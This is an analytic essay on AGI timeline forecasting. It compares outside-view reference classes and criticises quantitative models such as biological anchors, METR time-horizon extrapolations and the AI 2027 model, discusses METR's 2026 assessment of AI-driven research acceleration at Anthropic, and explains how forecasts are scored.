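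The model's bigger limitation is that it leaves out what AI can do. Davidson noted in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. The same omission now makes them too low. The person in isolation has heard of six more failures since 2020, so their estimated chance of AGI in the next year has fallen from 1/364 to 1/370. They don't know that in those six years AI went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

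Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, and it can be used to work out how much evidence confident short timelines require. With ten of the sixteen years left, his 8% chance of AGI by 2036 has shrunk to about 5%. To move from 5% to 50%, a person needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. One impressive demonstration is unlikely to be evidence that strong, but everything AI has done since 2020 might be.

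### What the models said in 2022

In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI compared Davidson's model with two other outside views and two inside views. The figures show what these models implied in 2022, and their milestones differ slightly.

| Model | Type | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 1% | 25% | 2064 |
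| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 6% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Outside | 3% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights | Outside | 4% | 8% | After 3000 |

Biological anchors is Ajeya Cotra's computation-based model. The whole brain emulation model estimates when a computer could run a detailed copy of a human brain, which isn't quite the same as when AGI will arrive. The phase-transitions model is based on how many times the world economy doubled between past leaps in its growth rate. The insights model uses a count of major discoveries in AI since 1945 and a guess at what share of the necessary ones they represent, and assumes that the rest will come at the same steady pace.

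The medians are decades or centuries apart, but the models gave similar probabilities of AGI by 2030. Davidson's outside view even gave a higher probability than one of the inside views did. The forecasts differed mainly over the following two decades, when Cotra's model projected that computing power would reach the necessary level. The outside views gave that period no special weight.

Epoch AI also reviewed five judgement-based forecasts. Three had earlier medians than any of these models, and the other two had medians of about 2060. The median on Metaculus was 2039, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, had a median of 2043. Both gave a probability of almost 30% by 2030. Samotsvety's dates had recently moved much earlier, and Epoch AI reports that this was in large part because the team had shifted its trust from outside-view models to inside-view ones. Epoch AI's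 own staff trusted the two kinds of model almost equally.

### Hanson's survey

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, has made the best-known case that an outside view points to long timelines. According to notes by the research group AI Impacts, he thinks the current AI boom doesn't look different from earlier ones. Nobody knows how much research remains, so he sees no good reason to think that AI is about five years from human level when it could as easily be halfway there. He also distrusts researchers who say that AGI is 50 years away, because people tend to be overconfident about abstract and distant things, and because their dates change a lot with the wording of the question.

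Hanson preferred to ask researchers about something they had seen for themselves. At a 2012 conference in his old field, he asked people who had worked in it for twenty years how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they mostly agreed with his own answer of 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At a steady pace, a field that covers 10% in twenty years needs another 180 years, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go, and perhaps many.

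Over the next five years Hanson put the question to experts in other areas. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years before, so that they wouldn't pick out only the parts that had gone well. Melanie Mitchell answered 5% for reasoning by analogy, Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level more than twenty years earlier.

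The answers depend heavily on who gives them. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated the responses of Hanson's roughly 15 experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The group had asked more than 100 machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and their answers implied only 36 years. Hanson suggested that the estimates differed because his experts had all spent at least twenty years in their fields. In the larger survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years' experience implied 24. Veterans may have a better sense of how hard the problems are. But if most of the progress was recent, they would also report a lower average rate of progress because they count the slow years before it.

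When earlier surveys asked AI researchers for a date, they said human-level AI was 30 or 40 years away, but researchers' estimates of past progress implied a far longer wait. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested one explanation, that asking for a date invites an optimistic inside view, while asking about past progress invites an outside view. The 2016 survey doesn't support this, because it asked the same researchers both questions and both sets of answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020. The gap probably had more to do with which experts Hanson happened to ask.

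The assumption of a steady pace matters even more than the choice of experts. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, and its pace then starts to double every five years. It will cover the remaining 95% in about 29 years instead of 380. In the 2016 survey, 67% of researchers said progress in their field was speeding up. At a steady pace, Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% implies that language processing had another 80 years to go. ChatGPT came out nine years later. It fell short of human ability in many ways, but progress had plainly sped up.

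### Choosing the past cases

Hanson's survey treats the future of AI as a continuation of its past. Other forecasters have compared AGI with quite different things.

A sceptic can treat an argument for short timelines as the latest in a long line of failed predictions. One LessWrong user went further and classed belief in an AI-driven "Singularity" with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the user said had never come true. Past failures are a good reason to distrust the people who make such predictions. But we would see the same failures whether AGI was five years away or five hundred, because any prediction of AGI by a date now past must be wrong if AGI doesn't exist yet. Davidson's model is a more careful way to learn from a run of failures, and it implies that we can learn little from them.

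AGI could also belong with major technologies, where it fits two of Davidson's classes that imply very different dates. His third class, inventions that transformed the whole of society, has only two members, which makes such events look very rare. His first class is technologies that a scientific field set out to build. If AI took the median time of the 11 successes on his list, AGI would arrive 75 years after 1956, in 2031. That estimate is too optimistic because the list contains no failures, but nobody has a good list of the failures.

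Hanson's favourite reference class is the history of growth. He divides it into periods, each with its own typical doubling time: about 34 million years for the size of animal brains, 230,000 years for the population of human hunters, 860 years for farming societies, and 15 years for the modern economy. Each period grew roughly 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. Hanson inferred that the next might have a doubling time of one or two weeks. This outside view has a more dramatic conclusion than many inside views, but it doesn't imply that the change will come soon. In a 1998 abstract, reprinted in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he estimated from historical trends that fast growth might begin in about a century and a half.

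AI's own recent progress is the reference class most favourable to short timelines, and the one that most closely resembles AI's near future. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic staff's survey estimates of the coding speed-up from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. But these surveys cover a short period at one company, and a recent trend can't show whether something will interrupt it.

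Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value because AGI would be unprecedented. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been making a stronger version of this argument for years. In an email exchange with Hanson, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that an outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one, and that analogies don't qualify because people tend to choose them after deciding on the answer. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing didn't require past cases to be so similar.

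Yudkowsky developed the argument in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that an outside view works well for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they usually finished. The new essay was much like the many they had written before, so their past record was a good guide. In the debate about AI, each side picks its own set of past cases. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and offers a class of his own to show how easy it is. He compares self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the point at which human design began to replace evolution, and infers that anyone who expects business as usual will look absurdly cautious.

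Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which reference class was right, but that doesn't help anyone choose one beforehand. If AI transforms the world within days, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If it speeds up the whole economy more gradually, they will say it resembled the invention of agriculture. If nothing happens, they will say it resembled a failed prophecy.

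Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He sees the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Outside views rely on features that anyone can observe and have proved useful before, while inside views rely on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought that Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "self-improving", didn't have a good enough record. The LessWrong post *The outside view isn't magic* similarly argues that finding projects with a similar budget, staff and purpose is ordinary induction, and that a statistician could put the same features into a regression. A forecaster who adds more features moves gradually from an outside view toward an inside one.

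Yudkowsky is right that no single reference class deserves automatic trust. But his argument doesn't support short timelines, because someone who rejects every reference class still needs a reason to prefer an early date to a late one. He preferred to reason about causes, and thought this could justify only weak and vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. In the 2005 email he said that any attempt to date AI's arrival is bound to fail, which applies to 2030 as much as to 2130.

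The classes are also more useful together than Yudkowsky's tennis match suggests. If several reasonable classes give similar answers, the choice between them hardly matters. If the answers are far apart, as they are for AGI, the forecaster learns that past cases are consistent with a wide range of dates and that a narrow forecast needs other evidence as well.

### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

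Daniel Kokotajlo once recommended that people use the outside view far more than came naturally to them. By 2021 he thought the phrase was doing more harm than good, and proposed that people stop using it. People were applying it to many different habits, including deferring to experts, extrapolating a trend and distrusting any conclusion that sounds weird. Reference classes had a good reputation because of their success in forecasting tournaments, notably those run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Kokotajlo complained that people were using this reputation to justify the other habits, which the tournaments hadn't tested.

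The wider meaning is still in use. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander leaves some probability for very late dates partly because of an "Outside View argument", by which he means that some smart people disagree with him. That may be a good reason to be less certain, but it isn't based on how long past projects took.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, defended the phrase "outside view". He thought most of the habits on Kokotajlo's list were forms of statistical reasoning from similar cases, and that Tetlock's work was therefore relevant to them. He also accepted rough statements such as "people making political predictions don't use the outside view enough". But he agreed that anyone examining a particular forecast should be more specific. If someone takes their timeline from a survey of experts, a general claim that outside views are better doesn't show whether to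 trust those experts. Neither he nor Kokotajlo wanted a debate about which view is better overall.

They disagreed more about which mistake is common. Garfinkel thought people are naturally drawn to causal arguments because these are more interesting to make and let people show off what they know. He accepted that the effective altruism movement partly offsets this by admiring people who seem modest about their own reasoning. He also said that many people made the opposite mistake with COVID, reacting too slowly because they put too much weight on what they took to be an outside view.

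Garfinkel's main example was some people's argument that AI reached the intelligence of an insect at about the time when computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain. If so, human-level AI might arrive when computers matched the human brain, which could be soon. Garfinkel pointed out that people had also compared earlier machines to insects. Around 1990, the roboticist Hans Moravec described the best machines as having minds like those of insects. For part of the 1990s, another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, tried to build robots with insect-like intelligence as a first step toward human-like intelligence. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the computers of the 1970s had already reached roughly insect level. If experts can judge machines from three different decades to be at insect level, that judgment is weak evidence of how intelligent the machines of any one decade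 were.

Another commenter replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and that people often say "insect-level" when they mean "pretty dumb". The commenter also thought Bostrom had made a broader argument that held up well, which was that early AI had failed because computers were too small. Researchers had since begun to compare AI with real insects, for example on a vision test that scientists had given to bees. Garfinkel agreed that the old cases count for less against a claim based on careful comparisons, but he still thought they had been a fair reason for suspicion when the claim was based on loose impressions.

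Garfinkel's reference class avoids much of the trouble that Yudkowsky described, because it tests one premise of an inside-view argument rather than predicting when AGI will arrive. That test requires only a few earlier occasions when people believed the same thing. Someone could test the idea that AGI needs just one more ingredient in the same way, by collecting past claims of this kind and checking what happened once researchers added the ingredient.

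## How fragile are the quantitative models?

Past cases are consistent with a wide range of dates for AGI, so forecasters who want a narrower range build numerical models of AI progress. The landmark model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which uses quantities such as the brain's computing power to estimate the computation needed to train a human-like mind. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

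Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach couldn't work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", opens with an imagined 1988 conversation with Hans Moravec, who had projected strong AI for 2010. Yudkowsky argued that AI won't use computation the way biology does, so knowing how much the brain needs helps very little in predicting when AI will arrive. Earlier estimates had started from the computation of a single brain, while Cotra's approach allowed for about ten trillion times as much. If two biological anchors can be that far apart, biology doesn't constrain the date much. Separately, he suspected that Cotra's dates were too late.

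Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the report, replied that it was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. He argued that if developers will be able to afford a brute-force method by about 2052, AGI will probably have arrived by then, through that method or a better one. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. He thought that spare computing power might not make up for not knowing how to build AI, in which case 2052 isn't a safe upper bound either.

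In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander found that most of the model's disputed assumptions had held up, including the importance of scale, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. This fits Karnofsky's reading of 2052 as an upper bound better than a reading of it as a best guess, because an upper bound allows for any earlier date. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for choosing between 2028 and 2045.

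### Extrapolating time horizons

By 2025 many forecasters had switched from brain-based estimates to METR's time horizons. METR has people complete a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time or, for a stricter measure, 80% of the time. In 2025 the 50% horizon was about four times as long as the 80% horizon.

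METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months most recently. The post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the faster pace means a tenfold increase every year. Its author thought that at least one of three things must be true: AI can reach top scores on these benchmarks without being close to AGI, the pace will soon slow, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

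If the doubling time D stays constant, the wait until AI reaches a target horizon is

wait = D × log₂(target / current).

Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at four months per doubling.

But the doublings may get faster. Perhaps a person who can manage a one-year project needs few extra skills to manage a two-year one, and the same is true of AI. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before. The first takes D, the next D(1 − r), the one after that D(1 − r)², and n of them take

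wait = D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r.

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the wait never exceeds D / r. With D = 4 months and r = 0.1, AI passes every target within 40 months, even a time horizon of a million years. The table compares this curve with steady doubling and with a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. All three start with a horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months.

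| Target (working time) | Each doubling 10% longer | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 26 months | 21 months | 17 months |
| One month | 41 months | 30 months | 22 months |
| One year | 74 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1,000 years | 254 months | 84 months | 36 months |

The curves are nine months apart for the one-week target, a gap that is hard to detect in a few years of noisy data, and almost four years apart for the one-year target. A forecaster can't easily tell from the past record which column to use, and that choice matters more than anything else in the table.

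Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models. This is a good reason to doubt that progress has followed a single steady trend since 2019. But a one-time jump to a faster steady pace looks much like a pace that keeps rising for the first year or two.

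The target is uncertain too, since nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. This is partly because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to check the result, while much real work has neither. Using the 80% measure instead of the 50% one delays reaching the same target by two doublings, or eight months in the steady case.

### The critique of the AI 2027 model

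*AI 2027* came with a timelines model, mainly the work of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique.

Titotal mainly criticized the choice of curve. The simpler of the model's two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The authors gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. By the formula above, that curve reaches infinity after 45 months, and titotal got a complex number when he calculated the horizon it implied for 2030.

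Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks was enough. This disagreement would put their dates 28 months apart if the horizon doubled at a steady rate, but only about eight months apart if each doubling took less time than the last.

The starting point mattered just as little. A Reddit user reran the simulation with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which should have added 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at a steady pace. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

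Titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. One was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. But if companies once waited seven months and now wait one, the models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, and true progress was slower than it looked. The shorter wait is therefore evidence against the curve. Another argument was that a general AI should eventually have an infinite horizon, but the authors themselves weren't sure of that.

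The simulation also used the same values in every run for the two inputs whose uncertainty mattered most, the 10% reduction and the 15-minute starting horizon. It drew many of its other inputs at random to reflect what the authors didn't know.

On top of the curve, the model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. This applied even in the case labelled "exponential", which therefore grew faster than an exponential. When Titotal ran this part of the model backwards in time, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. With the speed-up included, the model's central version of the shrinking curve didn't match the historical horizons well.

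The forecasters preferred their other method, which began by estimating when AI would max out RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. They had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, with a ceiling they chose, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had set by judgement. Jurkovic's dates were mostly earlier than the curve implied. Titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word after finding the judged dates in one of its tables, but still thought most readers would misunderstand.

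A widely shared graph of the forecast wasn't an output of the model. It also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons would have made the fit look worse.

To show how little METR's 11 data points constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, that put superhuman coding anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never.

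### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the shared graph didn't represent a typical run of the model and that the RE-Bench step perhaps shouldn't be there. They dropped the argument about release dates, and promised to say clearly that the "exponential" case speeds up and that the RE-Bench dates included judgement.

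Lifland had already revised the model by then. The new version let the size of the reduction vary, and its medians were 2029 and 2030, a year or more later than before. It still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The two authors first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but Lifland later edited this to say that it plausibly would.

They defended their method, saying that several important influences on AI progress lack good data and that a modeller should estimate them anyway. This is a fair point, since leaving out a factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect. They also defended the shrinking doubling times, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, even if nobody can say exactly where the change begins. They called their model the least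 bad one available and invited others to do better.

One commenter found this unsatisfying because a forecast that depends on intuitively chosen settings is a different kind of evidence from a plain extrapolation. If small changes in the settings move the answer a lot, the model adds little to the forecaster's intuition. Another commenter thought readers should treat the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends, not as the source of the authors' beliefs.

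The second commenter's description seems right. The simulation added little support for 2027 beyond the judgement of the people who chose its inputs. But the model's fragility doesn't show that 2027 is too early. Titotal offered no rival forecast, and most of the six curves reached superhuman coding within ten years.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

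New measurements explain part of the change. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR updated its method and new models kept to the fast trend. This alone shortens any wait by 27%. But he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of a measured trend. At four months per doubling, that takes about six months off the wait.

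By August, the forecasters had concluded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up. Both criticisms resemble titotal's. The forecasters added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

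All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. It would be more so if different people had chosen the settings for each. The authors' own overall forecasts still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
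| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead and Lifland work on the same model as Kokotajlo, with the same data. Their early dates almost match his, but their late dates differ from his by decades.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of these forecasts depend on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, which outsiders could only guess at until November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic, with what Anthropic called "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for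 the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

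The result depends on whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Including the unreleased models rules out that interpretation, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but was much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

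Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations, so that material may well strengthen the case without settling it.

At least the assessment does more than repeat what the company had told the public. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe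 from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the result is more significant than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

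1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
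3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That might bring the figure today to about 10.

She means that each researcher in effect lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on the equal weighting in the middle step. Tripling algorithmic progress takes about 5 times the labour if progress depends on labour to the power of 0.7, but 39 times if the power is 0.3. Cotra says that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, but notes that 10 fits the speed-up of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

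Developers' reports of how much AI speeds them up have a poor record. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

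An error of that size can make a small slowdown look like a gain, but it can't account for a very large speed-up. Dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8, which is within Cotra's range. But nobody has tested how badly people misjudge large speed-ups, and a researcher who now supervises several AI agents has no recent experience of doing the same work alone.

The surveys have other weaknesses. When Anthropic reported in April that staff using Claude Mythos felt four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In its own questionnaire that month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, since AI can help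 people finish many low-value tasks quickly.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted in August that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up, but argued that the trend would still be informative if the bias stayed the same. In seven months, reported coding speed had risen from 1.25 to 4 times normal, so the excess over 1 had doubled more than three times. But whether the trend is informative under a constant bias depends on the kind of bias. If staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the trial, the true figures were about 0.84 and 2.7. The excess would then have been negative at the start, so it would have no doubling time. Coding speed would still have improved a lot, but there would be no basis for extrapolating the improvement as an exponential.

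Output is easier to count than time saved. In July, METR (2026) considered how much more Anthropic's researchers would get done overall if they were producing eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, their total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. Other standard models also give a factor above 2. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with other work, which makes the figure too low. But it also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and the figure is too high if the new code is worse or less concise.

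Repeating the randomised trial with current models would be the best check, but it is getting hard to do. Volunteers' reluctance to work without AI already skewed METR's follow-up in early 2026, and fewer people will agree to take part as AI becomes more useful.

### An error in the slow direction

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. All of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance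 of arriving before 2029.

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They said METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change, and admitted that they had written the update quickly and might have made modelling errors.

Several simple methods point to similar dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
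| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly rely on about a year of data from one company. If that year was unusual, they are all wrong for the same reason.

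The full model had not predicted the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The acceleration also surprised some informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the team had used, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year, according to Mowshowitz, who was not surprised himself.

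The miss counts against the common suspicion that the model was tuned to produce early dates, since its forecast was too slow. It strengthens titotal's complaint that the model understated the uncertainty, although titotal had mostly worried about forecasts that were too fast. Nobody has tested the model's shape, so it could be wrong in either direction.

The significance of the miss depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.8. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution is only 1.24, and Greenblatt's forecast was fine. The model gave a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more, so someone who believed it would need evidence 24 times as likely under such a speed-up as under a smaller one to reach even odds. It's doubtful that an estimate with such wide error bars is that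 strong. Taking 1.7 as given therefore largely meant setting the model aside. That may be the right response to a model that has just failed, but it makes the February 2027 date in the last row hard to trust, because the date comes from the few runs that happened to match METR's figure, and they may have matched it for the wrong reasons.

The forecasters tried one correction, which also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than most of the matching runs contained. They hadn't reached a firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. A forecaster whose model has failed for unknown reasons should normally become less certain and allow for both earlier and later dates, but these forecasts became more concentrated. In August, Lifland's 10% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder were more than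 40 years apart. By November, he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive within the next 14 months.

Another reason for caution is that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to decide which research is worth doing. In the runs that matched METR's figure, AI's judgement about research had typically reached the level of the median human researcher by September 2026. METR published some evidence on this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updates its time-horizon work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring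 philosophical arguments.

Those AI models were public, and Anthropic's internal ones may be better. Designing tests is also only one kind of research. But a median researcher at an AI company could probably design at least one useful test, so the filtered model seems to assume better judgement than AI has yet shown in public.

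## Which forecasters have been right so far?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But many AGI forecasters have also made predictions that can now be checked, about test scores, company revenues and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On those questions, most groups since 2022 have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

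### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event can't show whether 70% was the right number. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that half the questions on a list will turn out "yes" can be perfectly calibrated by answering 50% to all of them, but those answers don't help anyone tell which ones will be "yes".

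The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and information. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − outcome)²,

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 2% scores 0.96, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.25.

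A single surprise therefore makes the person who said 2% look terrible, but saying 2% can still be a good policy. Over many such questions, someone who always says 2% scores better than someone who always says 50%, as long as fewer than 26% of the events happen.

The score also gives people a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

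### Predictions of AGI that have come due

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but the predictor may never have to answer for it.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and people still cite this as evidence that expertise doesn't help. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that their public data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person had arrived at a date, and they agreed with the correction. The error didn't affect their finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years after they are made. For the newest predictions in the collection, made in 2012, that range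 runs from 2027 to 2037, so they could still come true.

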